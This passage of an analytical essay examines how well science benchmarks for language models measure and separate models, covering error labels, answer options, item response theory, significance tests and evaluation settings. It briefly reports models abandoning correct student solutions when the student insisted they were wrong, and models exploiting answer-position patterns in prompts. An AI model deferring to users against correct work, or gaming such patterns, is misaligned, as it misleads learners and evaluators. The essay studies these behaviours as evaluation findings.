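| Logical decomposition | 18.3% | 25.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that each style of prompting helps some skills and sometimes hurts others. However, they describe these percentages as a distribution, so the percentages are shares of the errors and must add up to 100%. When one kind of error becomes less common, the shares of the others rise even if their counts stay the same. For example, if 29 of 100 errors are in calculation and 15 of those disappear, the other 71 errors go from 71% of the total to 84%.

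How much of the rise this explains depends on the total number of errors in each column, which the paper doesn't give. If every wrong solution received a label, the total hardly shrank, since GPT-3.5's accuracy only rose from 9.6% to 12.2%, and causal-reasoning errors rose from about 17% of all problems to about 28%. But each solution gets only one label. A solution with both a wrong premise and an arithmetic mistake may count as a calculation error, and once the arithmetic is correct, the label goes to the wrong premise, which was there before.

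Judging by the percentages, the totals may have been much smaller. The three chain-of-thought figures match 8, 19 and 15 out of 59, and no smaller total produces all three. For the plain prompt, the smallest total that fits is 93, with 27 calculation errors and 17 of each of the others. If those are the real counts, calculation errors fell from 27 to 8, while causal reasoning errors went from 17 to 19 and logical decomposition errors from 17 to 15, so the other two barely changed. It is unclear why the total would drop from 93 to 59, though uneven discarding of labels could explain the drop. Either way, the fall in calculation errors looks real, and the supposed damage to other skills is doubtful.

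In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had human experts classify 120 randomly chosen errors by GPT-4o, then the best model on the benchmark. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question, and its 14 subjects include law and history as well as science. The experts attributed 39% of the errors to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. The rest fell mostly into small categories, such as failing to choose an option (5%) or misreading the question (4%). With 120 errors, each of the two largest shares has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the gap between reasoning and knowledge is within sampling error. The two categories are also hard to tell apart. When a model uses the root-mean-square speed of nitrogen molecules where the problem asks for the mean speed, it's not obvious whether it lacked the formula or picked the wrong one.

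The same paper compares scores with and without written reasoning, which may be a better test of whether a benchmark requires reasoning or only recall. Writing out its reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on the original MMLU, where Llama-3-8B's score fell by 3.9. If written reasoning doesn't help on a benchmark, the benchmark mostly tests what a model remembers.

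These breakdowns describe a particular model at a particular time. In 2024, the experts attributed only 2% of GPT-4o's errors to bad annotation. In the 2026 Yale audit of physics sets, reviewers found a real model error in only 12 of 250 rejected answers. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, so faulty questions account for a growing share of the lost points.

### Where long solutions break

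Labelling an error after the fact shows little about how the solution reached it, so Gao and colleagues tried a more direct method with CFE-Bench. They took the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, including 126 in the text half, and had a model split each instructor's solution into steps, each a small question with its answer. People checked the steps. The typical solution has about eleven.

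They then took Gemini through the solution one step at a time. Each prompt contained the original problem, the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the next question. Gemini typically got steps right 80% to 90% of the time on problems it had failed as a whole.

Even with those rates of step accuracy, a model can often fail to solve the whole problem. A model that gets each of eleven steps right 85% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes correctly only 0.85¹¹ ≈ 17% of the time. At 94% per step, it finishes correctly about half the time.

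But this simple multiplication can't be the whole explanation. If errors occurred at a constant rate per step, the failed problems would have had solutions about two steps longer than the solved ones. The failed problems averaged 10.9 steps and the solved ones about 10.6. So length matters less than expected, and a few hard steps probably cause most of the failures.

The second experiment points the same way. Gao and colleagues asked Gemini for the final answer while giving it different kinds of help:

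- the small questions up to some point in the solution, with their answers
- the same questions without the answers
- one step only, with its answer
- one step only, without its answer

Giving Gemini the answers to intermediate steps helped much more than giving it only the questions, especially around the middle of a solution, where a step tends to combine several earlier results. One step with its answer helped nearly as much as all the questions up to that point without answers. Gemini apparently had trouble producing correct intermediate results and retaining them, rather than planning the solution.

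A supplied value could also help in other ways. A value from near the end of a solution gives away most of the answer. A value from the middle can also reveal which convention or reading of the problem the instructor had in mind, which would help even if the model had not lost track of the derivation. Ambiguous problems are likely to be overrepresented because the experiment covers only failed problems. The experiment also used only one model, and others may fail differently.

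Gao and colleagues also found that Gemini's solutions to the text problems had about 14% more steps than the instructors', which they interpreted as inefficiency. Gemini could equally have been writing down steps that the instructors did in their heads.

### What the answer options add

SciBench's textbook problems have no answer options, but many science benchmarks do, and the options change what a score measures. The best evidence comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*. To create GPQA-General, they removed the four options from each question in GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions of GPQA, and had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to stand alone.

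Scores fell by half or more when the answer options were removed. Some of this drop is inevitable because a model can no longer guess from a list. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored on the original questions if it had known only the answers it got right without options and guessed blindly on the rest.

| Model | Without options | With options | Expected from blind guessing |
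|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 25.8% | 60.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 50.0% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 16.9% | 55.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 5.6% | 36.7% | 29% |

Every model scored 7 to 18 points higher than guessing alone would explain, so the options also help in other ways. A model can rule out implausible options, or rework the problem when its answer isn't listed. The two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, gained the most, which fits this explanation because they have room to check several options.

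Solving the Planck problem as a free-response question requires evaluating a steep exponential accurately. If it were multiple choice, with options 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, 4.39 and 3.95 × 10³³, anyone who knows that an unlit lamp doesn't glow blue could pick the right one without a calculation. Something similar happened to some of SciBench's problems when MMLU-Pro included them with wrong options written by GPT-4-Turbo.

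The size of the drop on GPQA-General is less certain than its direction. GPT-4o did nearly all of the conversion, including checking its own output, and it gets only half of the original questions right. Removing the answer options also changes what some questions test. One asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Among the original options, only 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is large enough. Under the new reference answer, anything well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts is correct, so even a wild overestimate gets the point.

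Including answer options may change which model ranks higher. QwQ-32B beat GPT-4o by about 5 points with options and lost by about 5 without them. With 198 questions, both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but someone who used only one version would have ranked one model above the other.

### Is it really physics?

People report a score on a physics benchmark as if it measured physics ability. Whether a test measures what it is named after is a question of construct validity, a term from psychology. The construct here is physics ability, which nobody can observe directly, so the scores serve as evidence about it.

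There are two standard checks on what a test measures. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), so a model that does well on one set of physics problems should do well on another. They should also agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a physics score correlates as strongly with a history score as with another physics score, it may reflect general ability or model size, and there is little reason to call it a measure of physics ability.

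Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ran this kind of analysis on 4,395 open-weight models and 19 tests. None of the 19 is college science. They are multiple-choice tasks from a set called BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The standard tool is a factor model, which explains a model's score on test i by a few hidden abilities:

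xᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the model's abilities, each L is how heavily the test relies on the corresponding ability, and eᵢ is the effect of anything specific to the test, such as odd formatting.

The average correlation between two tests was 0.64, and a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. This factor was the largest influence on 15 of the 19 tests. Models with more parameters scored higher on it, and parameter count alone accounted for nearly half of the differences between models on the factor. Kearns argues that this "general ability" is largely a stand-in for size. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tests fell to 0.48.

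So size explains a good deal, but much is left unexplained. Kearns goes further and says that the general factor is an illusion once the statistical model includes size. His results don't quite support that. When he rescaled the scores to allow for accuracy levelling off near 0 and 100%, that change alone split the big factor into two of about 40% each, with or without size in the equations. Many models on the leaderboard he used are also variants of each other. An earlier team using the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly for that reason, so his 4,395 models provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

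I would not assume the 72% holds for college science, where nobody has done the same analysis on this scale, but the warning still applies. When one model beats another by ten points on a set of chemistry problems, it may be better at chemistry in particular or better at nearly everything. Telling these apart requires scores on other chemistry sets and on sets unrelated to chemistry.

A lead can also come from the marking, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did on PHYBench before the Yale team corrected it.

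### What a final answer leaves out

A single score doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that scores 80% might solve the same 80% of the problems every time, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each one. Repeated attempts can distinguish these cases. On the corrected HLE-Physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% over four attempts (mean@4) but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once (pass@4). The gap comes from questions it solved on some attempts but not others. The average is the relevant figure for a student who asks each question once.

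Final-answer scores also leave out most partial progress. On CFE-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.0% of the separate answer values right but only 59.7% of whole problems. University exams usually give marks for working. SciBench used instructors' rubrics only for its closed exams, where GPT-4 scored 64.4% on a data mining midterm and 42.7% on the final, against class averages of 80.2% and 72.7%. These comparisons are old, but they are fairer than comparing a class average with a final-answer score, because the model and the students were marked the same way.

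Solving a problem is also different from judging someone else's solution. In tests by Apostolakis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the 200 truss problems on its own but confirmed a student's correct work only 78.0% of the time when the student insisted the work was wrong. It had failed 9 problems on its own, so at least 35 of the 44 correct solutions it didn't confirm were for problems it had solved.

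Accuracy did not predict this behaviour well. GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 64.5% of the problems but confirmed correct work 76.0% of the time, almost as often as Sol. Newer models largely avoid the failure: GPT-6 Astra confirmed correct work 96.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 98.5%. It is uncertain how much of the failure is deference to the student, because the team never asked the models about the same correct work in a neutral tone, and a model that tends to find fault with everything would also do badly. Each model had one attempt per problem, with one wording of the complaint.

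In a textbook exercise, the solver knows what to find, has the data and can assume that an answer exists, whereas a researcher has to decide what to ask, which effects to ignore and when to give up. Ansari and colleagues studied only closed-ended questions, each meant to have one definite answer, so even their corrected scores near 90% don't measure most of that work.

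## What lets a benchmark tell two models apart?

A benchmark can have sound questions, fair marking and no leaked answers, and still give two unequal models nearly the same score. This usually happens because the problems are too hard or too easy for both models. A gap in scores may also come from chance or from differences in how the evaluators ran the models.

### Floors, ceilings and guessing

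A benchmark separates two models poorly when both fail nearly every problem (the floor) or both solve nearly every problem (the ceiling). The two 0% scores on StudyBench's complete olympiad problems are at the floor. In 2024, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that four models of quite different quality scored between 78% and 82% on MMLU, already close enough to the ceiling to make them hard to rank.

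Faulty questions lower the score a model can reach by answering correctly. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty, so a model that answered every sound question correctly and never matched a faulty key would score about 93.5%. Above 90%, a lead of a point or two may only mean that one model matches more of the wrong answers in the key. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats a benchmark as no longer separating leading models once enough of them score above 90%. It therefore weights each benchmark by how far apart the recent top scores are, so that a saturated benchmark counts for less.

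Guessing compresses scores from below. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among n options on the rest. Its score is

k + (1 − k)/n

The table compares a model that knows 60% of the answers with one that knows 50%.

| Format | Knows 60% | Knows 50% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 70% | 62.5% | 7.5 |
| Ten options | 64% | 55% | 9 |
| Free response | 60% | 50% | 10 |

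Guessing on multiple-choice questions narrows the gap between two models' scores because the weaker model has more questions to guess on. If both models guess at random when they don't know the answer, the gap shrinks by a quarter with four options per question and by a tenth with ten. The actual effect may differ because models also rule out implausible options, which can help either model more.

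### How MMLU-Pro widened the gaps

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, designed to keep scores further from the ceiling. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and more than a year later the leading models were still at 86% to 87%. To remove the easy questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues gave all 13,937 MMLU questions to eight small open-weight models and deleted the 5,886 that more than four of them answered correctly. Business lost 60% of its questions, but mathematics lost only 16%.

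MMLU-Pro then added problems from SciBench, TheoremQA and a website of science and engineering exercises. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring each question up to ten. Human experts checked the answers, then reviewed options that Gemini 1.5 Pro had flagged as possibly correct but marked wrong. They found 1,953 correct options marked wrong in the MMLU part alone. The finished set has 12,032 questions, 83% of them with ten options.

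The team reported these scores, all with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 33.7% |

GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from 2.2 points to 8.9. Phi-3-medium's lead over Llama-3-8B grew only from 16.7 to 20.3, since neither model had been near the maximum score.

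Part of the increase in the gap between the top models is only arithmetic. On MMLU, GPT-4o's lead of 2.2 points over GPT-4-Turbo is about 307 questions. If both models had answered every deleted question correctly, that lead would be out of 8,051 questions instead of 13,937, or 3.8 points, with no new evidence that GPT-4o is better. Going from four options to ten would raise it to about 4.6 points if the models guessed blindly when they didn't know the answer. The remaining four points or so probably come from the harder problems the team added and from wrong options that are more difficult to rule out, which do provide new evidence.

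MMLU-Pro scores also depend less on the wording of the prompt. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's MMLU score usually varied by 4 to 5 points, and once by 11. On MMLU-Pro, scores usually varied by about 2 points and at most by 3.7. GPT-4o's 2.2-point lead on MMLU was therefore smaller than the usual effect of rewording the prompt, while its lead on MMLU-Pro was several times the usual effect there.

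By 2026, Gao and colleagues described leading models as close to saturating the whole MMLU series, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro as a legacy evaluation. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Some developers have stopped publishing MMLU scores for their newest models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, although *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers can also leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing.

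### A curve for each problem

Average difficulty is a crude way to describe a benchmark, because each problem separates some pairs of models and not others. Item response theory, a method from the study of human exams, gives every question its own curve. The curve shows how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. In the version that Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted to language models, the curve is

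P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the chance that the model's answer matches the key.
- θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the average model in the study is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between c and d.
- a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply P rises around b.
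- c is the lower limit, the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for example by guessing.
- d is the upper limit, the chance that an extremely strong model matches it.

Researchers start from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. A program then searches for the model abilities and question parameters that best fit the table.

On a free-response problem with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 1, a model with ability −1 has a probability of σ(−2), or 12%, of answering correctly, and a model with ability 1 has a probability of σ(2), or 88%. A few problems like this would be enough to tell the two models apart. If a were 0.5, the probabilities would be 38% and 62%, and telling the models apart would take many more problems.

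Two stronger models, with abilities 3 and 4, would solve the original problem 99.8% and 99.97% of the time. The difference in ability is half as large as before, but the gap in accuracy has shrunk from 76 points to 0.2. A benchmark would need about 2,450 such problems for that gap to reach two standard errors. If the problems had difficulty 3.5 and the same discrimination, the two models would solve them 27% and 73% of the time, and about eight problems would be enough.

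A problem helps tell two models apart only if its difficulty is close to their ability. SciBench needed hard problems to separate the models of 2023, but problems that every model fails separate models no better than problems that every model solves.

### Finding mislabelled questions

The upper limit d also helps find wrong answer keys. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often, so d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, even a very strong model rarely matches it, so d is low. The curve can also slope downwards, because an older model might pick the wrong option in the key by accident while a better one avoids it.

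Land and Bikel tested this on the answers of 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice questions. They first estimated the models' abilities, mainly from questions that better models got right more often. Then they fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. Setting d = 0 turns the formula into c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which falls as ability rises. A question looked suspicious if this falling curve fitted better than the rising one. For example, with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.4, a model of ability −1 matches the answer key 35% of the time, and a model of ability 1 matches it only 5% of the time.

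The method flagged 874 questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key, excluding questions with no single best answer. If those ambiguous questions also count as faulty, 81% of the 874 were faulty, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. A much simpler rule, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200.

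These figures are weaker evidence about science questions than about the other kinds in the study. Most of the questions ask which of several responses to a user is better, and only 32 of the 874 flagged questions come from the three mathematics and science sets. Land and Bikel flagged six questions in the science set, GPQA Diamond, but judging them would have required experts, so they assumed that every answer key was correct when they calculated precision. For the other sets, GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong after seeing the judgments of several strong models, so it could share their mistakes.

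The method needs results from many models. With 57 models, 97 of the 100 most suspicious questions had wrong keys. With 15 models, 85 did, and with seven, 71 did. Benchmark papers often test about a dozen models, as Hu and colleagues did in *SciCode-Verified*. The method also can't distinguish a wrong key from a hard question with a wrong option that attracts strong models, so Land and Bikel recommend using it to choose which questions people should review.

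If the reference number for a free-response problem is wrong, a model will almost never match it by accident, so every model fails and the curve is flat at zero. The curve looks the same if the problem is sound but too hard for every model. The doctoral exam set had this ambiguity, so its team had to review the problems that every leading model had missed.

The same data can also show signs of contamination. One model in the study, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the keys that the method had flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have trained on the benchmark's answers or on data produced by the same faulty labelling rules. Land and Bikel could not check because the developer has not released the training data.

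### Choosing problems to suit the model

If a problem is useful only near its own difficulty, evaluators can save effort by giving each model problems close to its level. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted the procedure from computerised school tests. They use the simpler curve with c = 0 and d = 1, and measure how much a problem reveals about a model's ability by its Fisher information:

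I = a² · P(1 − P)

A problem provides the most information about a model when the model's probability P of solving it is one half, which happens when the model's ability θ equals the problem's difficulty b. A problem with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 0 provides an information of 1 for a model of ability 0, but only about 0.01 for a model of ability 3. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred such problems would measure the first model's ability with a standard error of about 0.1 and the second's with a standard error of about 1, which is as large as the standard deviation of ability across all models.

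The procedure starts with one problem and a rough estimate of ability. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks the unused problem that gives the most information at that ability level. A correct answer usually leads to a harder problem, and a wrong answer to an easier one. The procedure stops after a set number of problems or when the estimate's standard error is small enough.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the curves to the results of 102 models. They then applied the procedure to six other models at many points during training and checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests similar abilities. The table gives the average error in rank, so lower is better.

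| Problems used | Accuracy on random problems | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

Choosing questions adaptively helps most when there are few of them, and with 500 the advantage is small. It also avoids bad questions, because they tend to have low discrimination (a), which the selection formula squares. Adaptively chosen sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.01 known mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in randomly chosen sets.

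The procedure doesn't remove the ceiling, though. The fit assigns the same maximum difficulty to every problem that none of the 102 models solved. A new model stronger than all of them quickly reaches this group, and the procedure can't rank the problems within it by difficulty. The curves therefore need refitting as models improve. All six test models were base models in training, far weaker than current leading models, and the benchmarks were general ones. College-level science sets would need their own fits, with results for each problem from many models.

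### When a gap could be chance

A score has a sampling error when it serves as an estimate of generalized accuracy. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n problems each, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The top two models on CFE-Bench are Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 268 of 449 problems correct (59.7%), and Gemini 3 Flash, with 249 (55.5%). The gap is 4.2 points. Its standard error is

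√(0.597 × 0.403/449 + 0.555 × 0.445/449) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 points. The gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so two equally good models would show one at least this large about one time in five. If the scores stayed the same, CFE-Bench would need about 1,090 problems for the gap to reach two standard errors.

The formula also shows that guessing increases the number of problems needed to separate two models. For the models that can solve 60% and 50% of the problems without guessing, the gap reaches two standard errors with about 200 free-response problems, 240 problems with ten answer options, or 320 with four.

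However, this standard error assumes that each model answered a separate sample of problems, whereas both Gemini models answered the same 449. Problems that both solve, or both fail, give no information about which model is better. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, looks only at the problems where the two models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss and should favour either model half the time. Let x be the number of problems that only the first model solved, and y the number that only the second solved. The gap in standard errors is then

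(x − y)/√(x + y)

For the Gemini models, x − y is 268 − 249 = 19. The result depends on how often they disagree.

| Problems where they disagree | Solved only by 3.1 Pro | Solved only by 3 Flash | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 40 | 21 | 2.4 |
| 151 | 85 | 66 | 1.5 |
| 219 | 119 | 100 | 1.3 |

The last row is roughly how often the two models would disagree if their successes were independent, and it gives the same result as the unpaired formula. The two Gemini models probably disagree less often, since they come from the same developer and some problems are hard for every model. The gap between their scores would reach two standard errors if they disagreed on about 90 problems or fewer. Gao and colleagues report only total scores, so readers can't tell whether it does. If benchmark teams released per-problem results, anyone could run the paired test.

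Under the paired test, deleting easy questions that both models solve adds no evidence, because x and y stay the same. The gap measured in standard errors also stays the same, even though the gap in percentage points grows. To strengthen the evidence, a team has to add problems on which the two models are likely to disagree.

Neither test accounts for errors that remain however many questions a benchmark has. GPT-4o leads GPT-4-Turbo by 2.2 points on MMLU, which is more than five standard errors by the unpaired formula because MMLU has so many questions. That lead is still smaller than the usual effect of changing the prompt.

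### How settings change the ranking

A model's score depends on the test conditions, and changing them can reverse a ranking. The scores below, from Wang and colleagues' tests on SciBench's textbook problems, are an example.

| Setting | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no examples | 33.8% | 41.0% |
| Chain-of-thought, no examples | 28.5% | 42.4% |
| Chain-of-thought, with examples | 30.4% | 39.5% |
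| Python, with examples | 43.2% | 28.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo leads GPT-4 by 7 to 14 points in the three settings without tools but trails it by 15 with Python. The percentages imply a test of 583 problems, so the standard error of each gap is a little under 3 points. Even the smallest gap is about two and a half standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo had become worse at understanding programs. It might also have written its code in a form that the test handled badly. The models are nearly tied when each is scored in its best setting, with GPT-4 solving 252 problems and GPT-4-Turbo 247.

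Anyone asking which model is better at college science therefore has to decide whether the models may use a calculator, and no analysis of the scores can settle that. For a student with access to Python, the last row matters most. Comparing GPT-4's score with Python to GPT-4-Turbo's score without it would be misleading, and this is an easy mistake to make when comparing results across papers.

**Examples and answer options.** In multiple-choice tests, the solved examples in the prompt can reveal the position of the correct answer. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) used 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and a randomly chosen "correct" one, so a model should score about 25%. When each question followed five solved examples with the correct answer in the same position as in the question, some models scored above 95% because they picked up the pattern, and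 a few mentioned it in their reasoning. None of the 13 models averaged below 40%.

Benchmarks that spread the correct answers evenly over the options have a weaker pattern, so this test exaggerates the usual effect. But the models differed a lot in how well they exploited the pattern, so a flawed prompt could create a gap between two equally knowledgeable models. Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer. The variance in scores when the correct answers moved then fell to about a third across several real benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

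Changing the options can also reorder models. *MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024) added an option of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to about two thirds of MMLU-Pro's questions. Both statements were true in some of these questions, and one or both were false in others. GPT-4o's average fell by 14.3 points to 60.6%, while Llama-3.1-405B's fell by 9.5 points to 62.6%, so GPT-4o went from almost 3 points ahead to 2 points behind. GPT-4o had written many of the new correct statements, but this doesn't seem to have given it an advantage.

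**Reasoning effort and output limits.** Developers let users choose how long a reasoning model works on a problem, and evaluators often cap the length of its output. Gao and colleagues limited models' reasoning on CFE-Bench to 16,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A model that needs 20,000 tokens for a long derivation gets cut off, so the gap between two models partly measures how concisely they reason. Unequal effort settings can also distort the gap, as may have happened on CritPt in the Yale audit.

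An open-weight model's score also depends on the service that runs it. Several companies may host the same model, and some round its parameters to save memory, limit the length of its answers or introduce bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 such services with copies of the same models that Artificial Analysis ran itself, and 24 of the services scored lower by more than chance would explain. An evaluator who tests a model through one of these 24 may wrongly attribute the lower score to the model. This problem is rare with proprietary models because their developers usually control how they run.

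Having a model attempt each problem more times averages out the randomness in its answers. When Artificial Analysis raised the number of attempts on a long-document test from 10 to 25, the average 95% confidence interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6, although the company changed the grader and corrected two answer keys at the same time.

Extra attempts at each problem don't reduce the error that comes from which problems happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose a model always solves half of 100 problems and always fails the other half. As an estimate of how the model would do on similar problems, its score has a standard error of 5 points, whether it attempts each problem once or a hundred times. If the model instead has a 50% chance of solving every problem, four attempts at each halve the standard error from 5 points to 2.5.

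Evaluators also have to count attempts the same way for every model. On the corrected HLE-Physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@4 is almost 13 points higher than its mean@4, so a table that mixed the two measures would show that gap between two identical models.

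## Do the benchmarks separate proprietary models from open-weight ones?

Wang and colleagues concluded that SciBench is hard enough to tell language models apart, partly because LLaMA-2 and Mistral did worse than the proprietary models in every setting. The table gives each model's average percentage score on the textbook problems.

| Model | Access | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought, with examples | Python, with examples |
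|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Proprietary | 41.0 | 42.4 | 39.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4 | Proprietary | 33.8 | 28.5 | 30.4 | 43.2 |
| Claude 2 | Proprietary | 14.9 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Proprietary | 9.6 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 19.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Open-weight | 6.2 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Open-weight | 2.4 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Open-weight | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

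The averages support the claim, since the weakest proprietary model is ahead of the strongest open-weight one in every column. Wang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4-Turbo, which beat Mistral-7B by 34.8 points with the plain prompt. But the largest gap between consecutively ranked models in each column is between two proprietary ones. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 is 18.9 points ahead of Claude 2, while GPT-3.5-Turbo is only 3.4 ahead of Mistral-7B. Separating the two GPT-4 models from the rest would fit the scores at least as well as separating proprietary models from open-weight ones.

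Some individual textbooks are also exceptions to the pattern. With chain-of-thought prompting and examples, LLaMA-2-70B beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on four of the ten books. On the larger set of physical chemistry problems from Atkins, it scored 13.1% to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 8.4%, or 14 correct answers against 9 out of 107. On the other three books, the difference was one or two problems. Chance could explain all four results.

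GPT-3.5-Turbo's overall lead in that setting isn't much more reliable. It solved 70 of the 583 problems and LLaMA-2-70B solved 49. The statistics textbook accounts for 19 of the 21 problems separating them, with GPT-3.5-Turbo solving 29 and LLaMA-2-70B solving 10. On the other nine books, they solved 41 and 39. Both models scored so low that SciBench could hardly have shown a difference between them in physics or chemistry.

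Wang and colleagues tested only three open-weight models, and these differed from the proprietary ones in more than whether their weights were public. The largest, LLaMA-2-70B, had 70 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 puts the original version at 1.8 trillion, about 26 times as many, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B both came out after GPT-4, so age doesn't explain the gap in scores.

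Other benchmarks of the time showed a similar gap. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, averaged results from four benchmarks, scaled so that the era's best result was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. By this measure, open-weight models didn't catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

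### A gap at the top or a line between the groups

A benchmark can separate proprietary models from open-weight ones in the sense that the best proprietary model beats the best open-weight one, or in the stronger sense that every proprietary model beats every open-weight one. SciBench's averages showed both, but most results since 2025 show only the first.

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies running small models on personal computers, but it also compares leading proprietary and open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and NaturalReasoning. SuperGPQA has about 26,500 questions from 285 graduate-level disciplines, and NaturalReasoning is a large collection of free-form questions, mostly in science, computing and mathematics. *SciVQR* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,254 science questions that each come with an image. The questions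 range from high school to graduate level, and 78% are multiple-choice.

The table adds the results for CFE-Bench, three of the physics sets that the Yale team corrected, and the truss problems.

| Benchmark | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points | Proprietary models below the best open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.4% | Qwen3-235B, 82.3% | 5.1 | 0 of 3 |
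| SuperGPQA, Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.5% | Qwen3-235B, 63.1% | 3.4 | 1 of 3 |
| NaturalReasoning, Saad-Falcon and colleagues | GPT-5, 82.9% | Qwen3-235B, 70.0% | 12.9 | 0 of 3 |
| SciVQR, Guo and colleagues | o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79.3% | MiMo-VL-7B, 69.2% | 10.1 | 1 of 4 |
| CFE-Bench, text problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64.9% | Qwen3.5-397B, 48.5% | 16.4 | 5 of 10 |
| CFE-Bench, figure problems | Three Gemini models, 48.6% | Qwen3.5-397B, 45.1% | 3.5 | 8 of 11 |
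| HLE-Physics, corrected | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.7% | Kimi K3, 72.8% | 5.8 | 1 of 3 |
| CMT-Benchmark, corrected | GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.2% | Kimi K3, 84.2% | 3.1 | 1 of 3 |
| CritPt, corrected | GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.5% | Kimi K3, 66.7% | 20.8 | 1 of 3 |
| TrussTutor-Bench | GPT-6 Astra, 97.0% | GLM-5.3-Flash, 74.0% | 23.0 | at least 2 of 10 |

A proprietary model leads in every row, by 3 to 23 points. The scores of the two groups do not overlap in only two rows, and in both the proprietary group consists of three flagship models.

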